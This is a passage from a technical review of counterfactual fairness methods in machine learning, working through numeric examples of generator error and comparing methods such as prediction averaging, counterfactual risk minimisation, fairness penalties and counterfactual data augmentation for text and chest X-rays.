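| Adds 0.9 to group 0, subtracts 0.9 from group 1 | 0.2 | −0.09 |
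| Adds 1.1 to group 0, subtracts 0.9 from group 1 | 0 | +0.01 |

The first generator reaches both limits, so no tighter bounds hold in general. The second makes the predictions just as unfair but more accurate, because understating the shift keeps each prediction closer to the best one for the person's own group. The third generator's errors are equal and in the same direction, so they cancel in the comparison between a person and their counterpart.

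### Where the bound stops applying

The theorem assumes that the best predictor has a value at every generated record and is smooth there, but the data do not define that predictor outside the training support. In the running example, the best predictor for group 1 is steepest at a score of 2, where its slope is 13. With the generator that adds 1.5, ε is 0.5, so measuring L on the data gives an upper bound of 6.5 on every gap. That bound can fail, because a predictor that matched the formula up to 2 and returned 100 above 2 would have the same training loss. It would give the person with a score of 0.8 a prediction of 50.66 and leave a gap of 46.68.

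Zhou and colleagues remark that the bound on total effect still holds for a learned predictor, because the proof doesn't require φ to be optimal. This is correct, but L must then be the learned predictor's own constant, and some predictors have no finite L. A nearest-neighbour prediction jumps when one neighbour replaces another. If it averages five neighbours and the new one's outcome is 3 higher, the prediction jumps by 0.6, however small the change in input. Predictions from trees and random forests also jump. A ReLU network has a finite L, but it may be steepest where there are no training cases.

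Their remark does not extend the bound on added risk. Extending it would require another term for the predictor's own errors.

Even where L exists, ε can be uninformative because a single badly generated record determines it. The generator's average error is more useful. With equal groups, the same argument shows that the total effect is at most L times this average. Ma and colleagues give a similar bound for predictors trained with their fairness penalty. It combines the learned predictor's own Lipschitz constant with the generator's mean squared error, and adds the value of the penalty. The modeller can measure the penalty, which is the gap on generated cases, but not the generator's error.

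### One person, two errors

The generator that adds 1.5 gives the person with a score of 0.8 a counterpart with 2.3. With equal groups, the distance between their PCF prediction and the right one, 3.97, splits into two parts:

½ · [φ(2.3, 1) − φ\*(2.3, 1)] + ½ · [φ\*(2.3, 1) − φ\*(1.8, 1)].

Here φ is the trained predictor and φ\* is the best predictor, extended above 2 by the same formula. The first part is the predictor's error at the generated record. The second part is the error the generator would cause with φ\* as the predictor, which is 3.42 in every case. If φ follows the formula above 2, the first part is zero and the total is 3.42. If φ continues in a straight line, the first part is −0.28 and the total is 3.13. If φ is flat, the first part is −2.23 and the total is 1.18.

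The flat tail does best because, as before, its error offsets part of the generator's. If the generator undershot in group 0, a flat tail would not help, because the generated scores would never reach the upper tail. The split between generator error and predictor error also depends on how one extends φ\* above 2, which the data don't determine. The total error doesn't depend on this choice.

The table gives results for this person and for the whole population. The mirror-image generator works in both directions. The blurring generator and the one that adds 1.5 are exact from group 1 to group 0, so in those rows the true counterpart gets the right prediction of 3.97.

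| Generator from group 0 | Predictor above 2 | Prediction for 0.8 | Gap to the true counterpart | Total effect | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 (correct) | any | 3.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x + 1.5 | same formula | 7.39 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 8.99 |
| x + 1.5 | straight line | 7.11 | 3.13 | 2.49 | 8.14 |
| x + 1.5 | flat | 5.16 | 1.18 | 1.68 | 4.19 |
| 2 − x (mirror image) | any | 1.62 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
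| 1.25 + x/2 (blurring) | any | 3.23 | 0.74 | 0.50 | −0.58 |
| None (best predictor alone) | any | 1.31 | 5.32 | 3.50 | −3.83 |

In this population, the correct generator produces only scores between 0 and 2. The predictor's errors above 2 therefore affect the result only if a faulty generator produces scores in that range.

The mirror-image generator leaves a gap of 1.80 for this person, larger than the gap with the flat tail. It gives them a counterpart with a score of 1.2. Their true counterpart has a score of 1.8, is averaged with a score of 0.2, and gets 3.42. Improving the predictor would not reduce the gap, because there is no distribution mismatch and the predictor is already the best possible at every record it receives.

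Three of the faulty versions add more error than the fairness requirement does. With the formula continued above 2, the generator that adds 1.5 raises the squared error by 8.99 beyond the unavoidable 3.83 and still leaves three quarters of the original total effect. Checking this predictor against real outcomes would at least reveal the loss of accuracy. The same check would not reveal the blurring generator's fault, because the predictions made with it are not quite fair and are therefore more accurate than the best fair ones.

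Group sizes also affect how much the generator's error changes each group's predictions. Suppose group 0 made up only 10% of the population. The generated record would then count for 90% of the prediction for a member of group 0, but only 10% for a member of group 1. With the formula continued above 2, the gap for the person with a score of 0.8 would grow from 3.42 to 6.15. Predictions for the smaller group depend more on the generator, which also has fewer cases from that group to train on.

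### Tests with controlled noise

Zhou and colleagues tested PCF on simulated data, where they knew every true counterfactual. They used the linear equations above, the cubic equations behind the running example, and two versions with yes-or-no outcomes. U followed a standard normal distribution, and most of the predictors were nearest-neighbour models with the default settings of a standard software library. They compared PCF with two rivals:

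- CFU predicts from the background factor alone, the approach of Kusner and colleagues.
- CFR, short for counterfactually fair representation, predicts from the background factor and the average of the real and generated features. Zuo and co-authors proposed it in 2023.

With exact counterfactuals, all three had a total effect of zero and PCF had the lowest prediction error, as the theory predicts. Small neural networks gave the same ranking.

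They then added normal noise to the true counterfactuals and to the background factors. All three methods became less fair and mostly less accurate as the noise grew, and PCF stayed best on both measures at every noise level. The linear case suggests that PCF does better because it always bases part of its prediction on the person's own record, which contains no noise, while CFU relies entirely on an estimated quantity. If the noise has standard deviation α, the groups are equal, and each method uses its exact formula, the total effect is about 1.13α for PCF and 2.26α for CFU.

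With a constant bias, CFU and CFR became fairer than PCF, though PCF still predicted best. When the experimenters also increased the random noise, PCF was again best on both measures. The bias favored CFU and CFR because the experimenters shifted the estimates for a person and for their counterpart by the same amount in the same direction. CFU and CFR therefore receive identical inputs for both and return identical predictions. PCF adds the bias to a different record for the person than for the counterpart, and the effects cancel only if the predictor is equally steep at both records and the groups are equally large.

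This advantage would probably disappear if the generator's shift were wrongly estimated, because its counterfactuals would then be too high in one direction and too low in the other. In the linear case with equal groups, CFU, CFR and PCF would each have a total effect of twice the error in the shift. According to the caption, the bias in the plotted results was only 0.001, while U has a standard deviation of 1, so the rival methods' advantage under a constant bias alone was probably small in absolute terms.

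### Isolating the predictor's share

In simulated data the best predictor is a known formula, so Zhou and colleagues also ran PCF with that formula in place of the trained predictor. The generator's error is the same in both versions, so any difference in results must come from the predictor. Noise and the constant bias both affected the version with the formula less. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the trained predictor had not learned well on the distribution of estimated counterfactuals.

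That is one plausible cause, but the comparison does not separate it from the unevenness of a nearest-neighbour predictor, which is present even where data are plentiful. The outcome noise in these simulations has a standard deviation of 1, so the averages of two separate sets of five neighbours differ by about 0.5 from chance alone, even if the true function is flat. Moving a generated record slightly can swap its neighbours and change the prediction by that much. The formula has no such unevenness, so it would beat the trained predictor even if every generated case fell in a dense region.

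The normal distribution also means that these experiments test sparse regions rather than missing support, and moderate noise puts few cases in the tails. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, about 0.7% of generated scores in group 1 would lie more than three standard deviations from the real mean, compared with 0.3% of real scores. The experiments include nothing like the generator that puts half its output in a range where nobody has ever scored.

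The bounds do not strictly cover these experiments either. Normal noise is unbounded, so there is no finite ε. The cubic predictor gets steeper without limit, so it has no L over the whole range, and the nearest-neighbour predictor has no L at all. The results support the general idea that small generator errors have limited effects, but they do not test the theorem.

Each plotted result is an average over five runs. Zhou and colleagues left out error bars because they would have made the plots "too messy", so the smaller differences between methods are hard to judge. Zhou and colleagues published their code, so readers can rerun the simulations to measure the spread.

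### Noise tests on real records and text

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* repeats the comparison on two real datasets, using ten random splits of the data, and reports the spread of the results. One dataset is the law-school data, with race as the attribute. The other contains short biographies, with gender as the attribute, and the task is to identify the person's profession from 28 options. The paper used fitted causal models to generate the "exact" counterfactuals for the law-school data. For the biographies, it split each text's vector into a part aligned with gender and a part independent of it, then flipped the gender-aligned part.

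They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the background factors, or 0.1 to the vectors of the biographies. PCF, CFU and CFR all had a total effect of zero with exact counterfactuals wherever the experimenters could run them. With noise, the total effects were:

| Task | Ordinary predictor | PCF | CFR | CFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | 1.219 | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.267 |
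| Simulated classification | 0.543 | 0.165 | 0.140 | 0.235 |
| Law-school grades | 0.723 | 0.056 | 0.045 | 0.087 |
| Professions from biographies | 0.094 | 0.049 | 0.045 | not possible |

Even with noisy counterfactuals, PCF removed 92% of the ordinary predictor's total effect on the law-school data, but only 48% on the biographies. CFR was fairer than PCF on three of the four tasks and practically tied with it on the simulated regression. This contradicts the simulations of Zhou and colleagues, where PCF was fairest at every level of random noise. The differences between the two methods are small but larger than their spread across splits, which was at most 0.004.

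Noise reduced accuracy only slightly. PCF's mean squared error rose from 0.826 to 0.847 on the simulated regression and from 0.828 to 0.829 on the law-school data. In the simulated classification, PCF's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 55.0%.

That last task also shows that PCF can lose its advantage when the predictor is poor, even if the generator is perfect. With exact counterfactuals, CFU and CFR both reached 58.9% accuracy, while PCF reached 57.1%. Under the theorem, PCF has the lowest cross-entropy when it starts from the Bayes-optimal predictor. This task measured accuracy instead, and it used a linear classifier to predict an outcome that depended on the cubes of the features.

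All the predictors in these tests were linear, so their outputs continued in a straight line (or, for probabilities, levelled off smoothly) outside the data. The tests don't cover predictors that behave more erratically there. In the two simulated tasks, the noise could not produce an impossible record, because it was added to the background factors and the true equations then turned those into features that a real person could have. For the biographies, the noise was added directly to the vectors, which can move them away from any real text. The biography test stopped at a noise level of 0.16 because higher levels gave poor results.

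### Sets of answers in place of single predictions

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* proposes a method that responds differently to generator error. It measures how badly each candidate answer fits the predictions for the real record and for the counterpart, then combines the two values, for example by averaging them. It keeps every answer whose combined value is below a threshold. The modeller sets the threshold using separate cases with known outcomes, so that the set of kept answers contains the right one for, say, 90% of people.

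With exact counterfactuals, a person and their counterpart get the same prediction set, even though the underlying predictor remains unfair. Noise in the counterfactuals makes the two sets begin to differ. The paper measures this difference as the share of their union that belongs to only one set. On the law-school data, it averaged 0.405 for ordinary conformal prediction and 0.029 for the averaging version with noise. The sets became somewhat wider, with an average length of 3.11 grade units instead of 2.85.

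Coverage hardly changed: the sets contained the true grade for 89.9% of students with noisy counterfactuals and 90.0% with exact ones. This is expected because the modeller calibrates the threshold with the same noisy generator that the method later uses, and coverage requires only that the calibration cases and the new cases are alike. By the same reasoning, coverage would stay about the same with the generator that adds 1.5, whatever the predictor did above 2, so a correct coverage rate is not evidence that the counterfactuals are right. With that generator, the sets would probably have to be wider, and they would no longer be fair.

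### What more data can reduce

Some generator error shrinks as the sample grows. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) studies rules for decisions such as whom to admit, and bounds how far a learned rule falls short of the best one. Under counterfactual fairness, the bound has an extra term of order √(d/n) for estimating the counterfactual features. If d is the number of features and n the number of cases, a hundred times as much data would make this term ten times smaller. But this assumes that the counterfactuals can be identified from the data.

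Generali Lince and colleagues obtain a slower rate for their method, which adjusts predictions among people of equal ability and needs no generated features. They divide ability into intervals and match the groups' predictions within each one. People in a narrower interval are more alike, but there are fewer of them. With the best interval width, the remaining unfairness is at most of order n^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor, so halving the bound takes roughly eight times the data. They also prove that no method can estimate the best fair predictor faster than this in the worst case. In their simulations, the unfairness fell much faster.

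As with the bounds for PCF, this guarantee requires a kind of smoothness: the distribution of predictions must not change abruptly with ability. When the modeller also has to learn the function that recovers ability from a record, an error in it can leave most of the unfairness in place. Generali Lince and colleagues inferred ability for the law-school students in three ways and report the results relative to an ordinary predictor:

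| How they inferred ability | Prediction error (RMSE) | Unfairness at equal inferred ability | Difference between the groups' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causal model of Kusner and colleagues | 1.054 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| A variational autoencoder | 1.003 | 0.290 | 0.716 |
| The same, with a penalty for information about race | 1.027 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

The plain autoencoder left information about race in its estimate of ability, so students with the same estimate were not equally able. Matching their predictions preserved much of the difference between Black and white students. This version also had the lowest prediction error, so a modeller who compared only accuracy would have chosen it.

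The last column can reveal a problem without true counterfactuals. If ability is independent of race and the predictions match at every level of ability, the two groups' predictions must match overall. A large remaining difference means at least one of these conditions fails. A small difference is weaker evidence that both hold, because the penalty forces the estimate of ability to look similar in both groups even if the estimate is wrong.

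## Training the predictor on estimated counterfactuals

An ordinary predictor has to extrapolate to a score of 2.3 because no training case has one. Counterfactual risk minimisation (CRM), proposed by Zhou and colleagues, adds such cases to the training data. For each real case with features x, attribute a and outcome y, it adds a second case with the estimated counterfactual features G(x, a, a′), the flipped attribute a′, and the same outcome y. The predictor then minimises

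E[ℓ(φ(X, A), Y) + ℓ(φ(G(X, A, A′), A′), Y)],

where ℓ is the loss and A′ is the other attribute value. A modeller can train on the doubled dataset from scratch or use the generated cases to fine-tune an existing predictor. At prediction time, Zhou and colleagues still average the outputs for the real record and its counterfactual, as in PCF.

Unlike this objective, the one printed in their paper pairs the generated features with the original attribute A instead of A′. This is probably a slip, since the proof in the appendix and the training set in the experiments both use A′. In the running example, following the printed version literally would create members of group 0 with scores between 1 and 2 and members of group 1 with scores between 0 and 1. No real person has either combination, so the predictions for real people would stay as unfair as before.

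An older method with the same name, from Swaminathan and Joachims's *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), learns a policy from logs of past decisions and their results, such as which advertisement a website showed and whether the user clicked. The log doesn't record what would have happened with another advertisement. The method reweights each logged result by how likely a new policy is to make the same choice, relative to the old one. It also caps the weights and penalises policies whose estimated performance has a high variance. It doesn't generate cases or change anyone's features, but it still has a support problem, because even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy if the old system never tried some choices.

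### Why the generated case keeps its label

The person in group 0 with a score of 0.8 has an expected outcome of 1.31, while their true counterpart, with a score of 1.8, has one of 6.63. CRM keeps the original person's label and so trains the predictor to expect 1.31 for the counterpart, which looks wrong at first.

With a perfect generator, this produces the right mixture. Half the training cases with a score of 1.8 in group 1 are real people, whose outcomes average 6.63. The other half are counterfactuals of people in group 0 with a score of 0.8, whose outcomes average 1.31. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean of all these outcomes, 3.97. Training cases with a score of 0.8 in group 0 have the same two sets of outcomes, so the prediction there is also 3.97.

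More generally, write m₀(u) and m₁(u) for the expected outcomes in the two groups at background factor u. A flexible enough predictor with enough data learns

P(A = 0 | U = u) · m₀(u) + P(A = 1 | U = u) · m₁(u)

at both records that belong to u. The expression is the same for both records, so the predictor is fair without any explicit fairness constraint. Zhou and colleagues prove something narrower, that among predictors that are already fair, CRM and PCF have the same optimum. For a fair predictor the two loss terms are always equal, so adding the second merely doubles the objective.

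The weights in this expression are the group shares among people with the same background factor U, whereas PCF uses the shares in the whole population. These shares can differ when U depends on the attribute. For someone in the remedial course with a U of 0.8, CRM with a perfect generator learns the most accurate fair prediction, 1.31, while PCF with an ordinary predictor gives 3.09.

If the school instead gave each generated case the outcome the counterpart would really have had, the generated members of group 1 would have the same outcomes as the real ones. Training would then reproduce the ordinary predictor, with a total effect of 3.5. Keeping the label therefore imposes fairness rather than estimating the counterpart's outcome.

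Researchers used the recipe before it had this justification. *Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) describes earlier work that added, for each person, a copy with a different protected status and the same outcome. Keeping the original labels is less suitable when the aim is accuracy on the changed cases. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) found that doing so had limited benefits for text classifiers, since changing a text can change its correct label. In the paper's method, people label a small number of generated texts, and a second classifier trained on pairs of original and changed texts labels the rest.

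### What a faulty generator teaches the predictor

Now take the generator that adds 1.5 to scores in group 0 and is exact in the other direction. The predictor still learns the right fair predictions for group 0, because the counterfactuals that arrive there are correct. In group 1 it learns different things in different ranges:

| Score in group 1 | Training cases | What the predictor learns |
|---|---|---|
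| 1 to 1.5 | Real only | The ordinary best prediction |
| 1.5 to 2 | Real and generated in equal numbers | An average over people with different background factors |
| 2 to 2.5 | Generated only | The outcomes of people in group 0 whose score is 1.5 lower |

At a score of 2.3, the only labels come from people in group 0 with a score of 0.8, so the predictor learns 1.31. PCF averages this with the 3.97 learned for the real record and returns 2.64, but the correct prediction is 3.97. PCF returns 3.73 for the true counterpart, so the two people's predictions differ by 1.08.

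| Method | Prediction for 0.8 in group 0 | Gap to the true counterpart | Total effect | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCF, ordinary predictor continuing the formula above 2 | 7.39 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 8.99 |
| PCF, ordinary predictor flat above 2 | 5.16 | 1.18 | 1.68 | 4.19 |
| PCF after CRM | 2.64 | 1.08 | 0.75 | −0.34 |
| CRM without averaging | 3.97 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

CRM is a clear improvement here. The result also no longer depends on how a particular model extrapolates, since there are now data between 2 and 2.5. But those data are biased, because a generated case that lands where nobody from the other group scores carries only the outcome of the person it was generated from. The averaging step then combines that person's record with a second prediction based on the same outcome.

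The last row omits the averaging and applies the retrained predictor only to the real record. This does about as well overall and better for the person with 0.8, because it never applies the predictor to a score of 2.3. Zhou and colleagues don't report this variant.

A worse generator can undo the benefit entirely. If every generated case in both directions fell outside the real data, the predictor would learn ordinary predictions for real people and give their generated counterparts the same predictions. PCF would then return the ordinary predictions, and the total effect would return to 3.5. The training loss would be lower than with a perfect generator, which assigns conflicting outcomes to the same record and so raises the mean squared error by 3.83. A modeller who chose between generators by CRM's training loss could therefore easily pick the worst one.

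Retraining doesn't help with pairing errors either. With the mirror-image generator, CRM mixes the outcomes of people with U of 0.8 and 0.2. It predicts 1.62 for the person with a score of 0.8 and 3.42 for their true counterpart, the same values PCF gives with an ordinary predictor.

### Tests on simulated students and census records

Zhou and colleagues tested CRM on two semi-synthetic datasets. For the first, they trained a variational autoencoder on the law-school data, with sex as the attribute. One decoder produces a student's race, exam score and college grades from background factors and sex, and a second produces the first-year grade. They then drew new background factors from a normal distribution, drew each student's sex, and ran the decoders. Running the first decoder again with the other sex gave the true counterfactual, which they used only to measure total effect, while the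 fairness methods used estimated counterfactuals.

The predictor was a neural network with two hidden layers of five units. PCF with CRM had a lower prediction error and a lower total effect than CFU and CFR. The ordinary predictor was more accurate than all three but the least fair. Zhou and colleagues blended each method's predictions with the ordinary ones in varying proportions, and the CRM blends were the most accurate at any given level of fairness. The pattern was similar within each sex. CRM also did better than PCF with an ordinary predictor in a direct comparison.

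The second dataset was a simulated version of the Adult census records. One autoencoder generated the population and another estimated the counterfactuals. The first autoencoder's encoder took the outcome as well as the features as input, so the two models did not match exactly. The results resembled those for the law students.

These results support CRM as a practical method, but the test populations suit it. The simulator draws background factors independently of sex, so the independence assumption holds by design. For the census data, the estimating model belongs to the same family as the model that defines the true counterfactuals, so its errors may well be milder than those of a generator applied to a real population. Zhou and colleagues also sized the law-school predictor to resemble the simulator. The simulator generates race, among other features, from sex, so a student's "true" counterpart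 could in principle also differ in race.

The choice of attribute also makes the law-school test fairly easy. Kusner and colleagues had found that sex hardly influences grades and exam scores in these data, so there was less unfairness to remove than there would have been with race.

It is also unclear why CRM helped. Zhou and colleagues introduced it to correct a distribution shift, but they didn't report how many estimated counterfactuals fell in sparse or empty regions. Noise in the generated half of the training inputs can also flatten the fitted function, which would make predictions less sensitive to generator error even where real cases are plentiful. Comparing the gains inside and outside the dense regions would help separate the two explanations.

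Generali Lince and colleagues later compared the approach of Zhou and colleagues with their own on law-school data, using exact counterfactuals:

| Method | Prediction error (RMSE) | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor | 1.032 | 0.136 |
| Predict from background factors only | 1.095 | 0.000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1.057 | 0.000 |
| Match predictions among people of equal ability | 1.038 | 0.148 |

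Generali Lince and colleagues write that the method of Zhou and colleagues "severely degrades predictive utility". That seems too strong for a 2.4% increase in error, especially as their own method left a slightly larger total effect than the ordinary predictor. Their method matches distributions instead of individual pairs, so a nonzero total effect is not a failure by their standard. They also describe Zhou and colleagues' method as penalising differences during training, which neither PCF nor CRM does, so it is hard to tell which version they ran. The comparison used exact counterfactuals, so it can't show how well CRM works with inaccurate ones.

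### Penalising differences between paired predictions

Instead of copying labels, a modeller can add a penalty to the training loss whenever a person and their estimated counterfactual get different predictions. Ma and colleagues minimise

(prediction loss) + λ · max over generators G of E[(h(X) − h(G(X)))²],

where h is the predictor and the maximum covers the ten generators they train. They set λ to 0.5 and let the user raise it for more fairness or lower it for more accuracy. CRM has no such setting, although blending its output with an ordinary predictor's has a similar effect.

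A moderate penalty leaves some unfairness even with a perfect generator. With squared error and groups of equal size, the best predictor keeps a share 1/(1 + 4λ) of the original gap. At λ = 0.5, a third of the gap remains, which is 1.77 for the person with a score of 0.8. The exact share would differ with cross-entropy, which Ma and colleagues use.

Cases outside the support make a penalty less effective, much as they do CRM. No real person constrains the prediction at 2.3, so a flexible predictor can avoid the penalty by setting that prediction equal to the one for 0.8, without changing its predictions for real people. One advantage of the penalty is that the finished predictor takes only the real record as input.

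In simulations based on the law-school data, Ma and colleagues predicted who would pass the bar exam and scored each method by its accuracy minus a multiple of its unfairness. Their method scored up to about 30% higher than the alternatives. For real census records, where the true counterfactuals are unknown, they measured unfairness as the gap between predictions on generated counterfactuals. That check is partly circular, because training had reduced the same kind of gap.

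They also compared their predictor with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Their predictor was 67.5% accurate, compared with 66.4% for COMPAS. The share of Black defendants wrongly rated as high-risk was 35.2% with their predictor and 42.0% with COMPAS, but the rate of missed reoffenders was higher, at 30.3% compared with 26.9%. Fewer false alarms are welcome, but they don't show counterfactual fairness, which concerns what each defendant's score would have been if a protected attribute such as race had been different.

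If one record is compatible with many counterfactuals, a penalty that compares only average predictions can miss a difference. For instance, predictions might have the same average under both attribute values but vary much more under one. Kher and colleagues therefore draw several counterfactuals per person and penalise any difference between the whole distributions of predictions, using the same kernel comparison they used to train their generator. This matches the definition of counterfactual fairness more closely, but the penalty still depends on the generator producing correct counterfactuals.

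### Robust training, pretrained predictors and abstention

Distributionally robust training minimises the worst average loss over a set of distributions near the training distribution. If the set contains only reweighted versions of the real data, it has no cases above 2, so the predictor remains unconstrained there. If the set also allows small changes to the features while outcomes stay fixed, a real person with a score of 1.9 and an expected outcome of 7.76 could move to 2.3. This would pull the prediction at 2.3 towards those for real people near the edge, much as a flat tail would. Robustness of this kind protects accuracy but doesn't make paired predictions agree, so the modeller would still need PCF or a penalty. Ma and colleagues' method applies a similar worst-case idea to the choice of generator.

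Zhou and colleagues suggest that a broadly pretrained model might be close enough to the best predictor to avoid retraining, and that PCF could then make it fairer with little loss of accuracy. They did not test this. Broad pretraining would help in the remedial course, where people with a score of 1.8 exist in the population but not in the dataset. But it cannot correct a wrong counterfactual. With the generator that adds 1.5, PCF is less fair when the predictor continues the formula correctly above 2 than when its predictions stay flat there.

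A system could also abstain when a generated counterfactual falls outside the support and pass the decision to a human. In the running example, it would abstain for everyone in group 0 with a score above 0.5 but for nobody in group 1. The person with a score of 0.8 would get a human decision while their true counterpart got an automatic one, so the abstention itself would be unfair. The school could reduce this problem by also generating a counterfactual of each counterfactual and abstaining if either falls outside the support. A score of 1.8 in group 1 maps to 0.8 and then to 2.3, so the system would now abstain for both members of the pair. This works here because the generator is exact from group 1 to group 0.

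Abstention would also miss people whose counterparts are wrong but fall inside the training support. For example, the person with a score of 0.4 gets a counterpart with 1.9, and PCF with an ordinary predictor leaves a gap of 2.31 for them. Even if the school excluded half of each group, the average gap among the rest would be 1.97, compared with 0.48 with CRM.

Prediction sets are a less drastic way to express doubt. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* considers three rules, which judge each candidate answer by its average fit, its worse fit or its better fit to the real record and the counterfactual. Under the worse-fit rule, an answer must be plausible for both, so the set can be empty when the two predictions are far apart. A school could treat an empty set as a reason to abstain, but the predictions can also disagree because the predictor is unfair, not only because the counterfactual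 is bad.

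## Results with generated text and images

Researchers were training text classifiers on edited examples several years before Zhou and colleagues proposed CRM. In the usual method, called counterfactually augmented data, people change as few words of a text as they can to change its correct label. The aim is for a model trained on both versions to learn which words determine the label. CRM instead changes an attribute that should not affect the prediction and keeps the label.

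### Edited text as training data

Training on counterfactually augmented data had a mixed record by 2021, and Joshi and He (2021) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. One of their examples comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second sentence, which follows from the first, says that the two children near the lady are eating something. An editor can break the inference by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If editors always change the verb, the number stays the same in every pair while the label flips. The model then learns to ignore numbers and fails on sentences where only the number is wrong.

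Joshi and He show the same effect in a linear model. Robust features keep their relationship with the label everywhere, while spurious features are related to it only in the training data. If the edits change every robust feature, training recovers the ideal predictor, which ignores the spurious ones. If the edits change only some robust features, the predictor also ignores the unedited ones, which can increase error more than ignoring the spurious features reduces it. For example, when the robust and spurious features are equally strong and the edits cover a quarter of the robust signal, the average squared distance from the ideal prediction is 0.30 with the edited data and 0.17 without it.

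They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model of the time, on 700 inference examples and 700 edited versions, all with the same type of edit. The baseline used a similar number of unedited examples. The table gives accuracy on test examples with different types of edit.

| Edits in the training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: number changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
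| None | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. In a second task, answering yes-or-no questions, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit, so training on one type does not always reduce accuracy on others. Using more types of edit in a training set of fixed size also improved accuracy on a different inference dataset.

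Edits can also strengthen spurious patterns. Inference models tend to treat many shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other, and to rely too much on negation words. Joshi and He found that the edited inference data made both biases worse, because the people writing the edits often made the same few kinds of changes.

The accuracy figures come from small training sets and a model released in 2019, so they are a poor guide to how current language models would perform. But the linear result assumes unlimited data, so collecting more edits of the same type would not fix the problem. The edited photographs of Jung and colleagues had the opposite problem, because the label stayed the same and the classifier could go on using features that the edit missed.

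Some methods generate labels and leave the inputs unchanged. In *Counterfactual Augmentation for Multimodal Learning Under Presentation Bias*, Lin, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) study recommender systems, which learn mostly from users' reactions to items that an earlier model recommended. They use a GAN to generate how users would have reacted to the other items. A single discriminator could make these generated reactions resemble reactions to recommended items, so they train one discriminator for recommended items and another for the rest.

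Their argument for the method assumes that the generated labels are close to the true ones, and their results suggest that poor labels can be worse than none. In one test, models predicted whether an Airbnb listing had a high or low price, after the experimenters had hidden most of the labels for listings that an earlier model rated low. On unbiased test data, accuracy was 84.8% without correction, 87.4% with their generator, and 81.8% with Dragonnet, an older network that they adapted to estimate the missing labels. However, Dragonnet received fixed text and image features, while the other models could fine-tune theirs, so bad labels may explain only part of its poor result.

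### Counterfactual X-rays and newly sampled ones

A generator can produce training images by altering real ones or by making new ones from random noise. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compared the two methods on about 187,000 chest X-rays. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

They resampled the training data so that sex predicted the diagnosis. At a bias level of 0.9, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. They trained generators on the biased data and added one generated image for every real one, with the proportions reversed. They then trained a classifier on the combined images and tested it on unbiased data. They also varied the share of training images that had labels.

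The table shows their results for generators that follow a causal graph, averaged over bias levels of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The figures are AUC in points, where 50 is chance.

| Share of images with labels | No generated images | Newly sampled images | Counterfactuals of real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.2 | 86.4 | 87.1 |
| 20% | 81.7 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| 10% | 80.4 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 78.0 | 82.4 | 80.4 |
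| 1% | 75.4 | 81.0 | 79.1 |

Counterfactuals did slightly better than new samples when every image had a label, but worse when few did. Ibrahim and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between quality and diversity. A counterfactual keeps the anatomy of a real patient, which makes it more realistic. With 1% of the labels, the distance from real images (FID) was 1.73 for counterfactuals and 3.31 for new samples. But counterfactuals can only vary the labelled patients available, so a small labelled set yields a narrow range of images. The explanation is plausible, and their diversity measurements support it. The differences between the two methods are small, though, and each result is an average of three runs with no measure of spread.

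The paper states that generated images helped at every label share and bias level, but there are exceptions. For example, with full labels and a bias of 0.9, newly sampled images from the causal generator lowered AUC from 85.1 to 83.5.

Neither method helped much at a bias level of 1, where every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion. AUC was 50.3 without generated images, 51.8 with new samples and 52.7 with counterfactuals, all close to chance. The generator's training data also contained no men with effusions, so it probably could not produce a convincing image of one.

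A second comparison varied which other attributes the generator changed along with the diagnosis. One version held them all fixed, an associational version changed those statistically related to the diagnosis, and a causal version changed only those the diagnosis causes. In the assumed graph, age affects the risk of effusion, and both age and effusion affect lung volume.

The associational and causal versions gave almost the same average AUC for counterfactuals, 81.5 and 81.7. But the associational version also changed patients' apparent age, so it tended to produce older patients with effusions and younger ones without, which reinforced a pattern already in the data. On X-rays from a different dataset, the gap between the highest and lowest AUC across age groups was 8.7 points without generated images. Counterfactuals reduced it to 7.7 points with the associational version, 6.7 with the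 causal version and 6.2 with everything else held fixed.

The causal version also needs the right graph. Reversing the graph's arrows removed its advantage in a test on coloured digits, where the experimenters had written the true equations themselves.

### Auditing with a separate generator

Xing and colleagues used generated X-rays to detect and reduce a bias. They trained effusion classifiers on data in which the view, front or back, increasingly predicted the diagnosis. They then used RadCF to switch each test image to the other view. The view should not affect the diagnosis, so a changed prediction suggests that the classifier relies on the view.

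Across ten levels of bias, the share of predictions that changed rose from 11% to 47%. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it was a poor indicator of this rise. Ordinary distortions, such as mirroring the image or changing its colours, caused no such rise.

They then tried three ways of reducing the reliance on view, with training sets of equal size.

| Added to the training data | Predictions that change with view, no bias | Predictions that change with view, strongest bias | AUC on real images, strongest bias |
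|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0% | 59.3% | 0.703 |
| Copies of rare combinations | 21.4% | 46.8% | 0.734 |
| Ordinary distortions | 8.8% | 65.5% | 0.714 |
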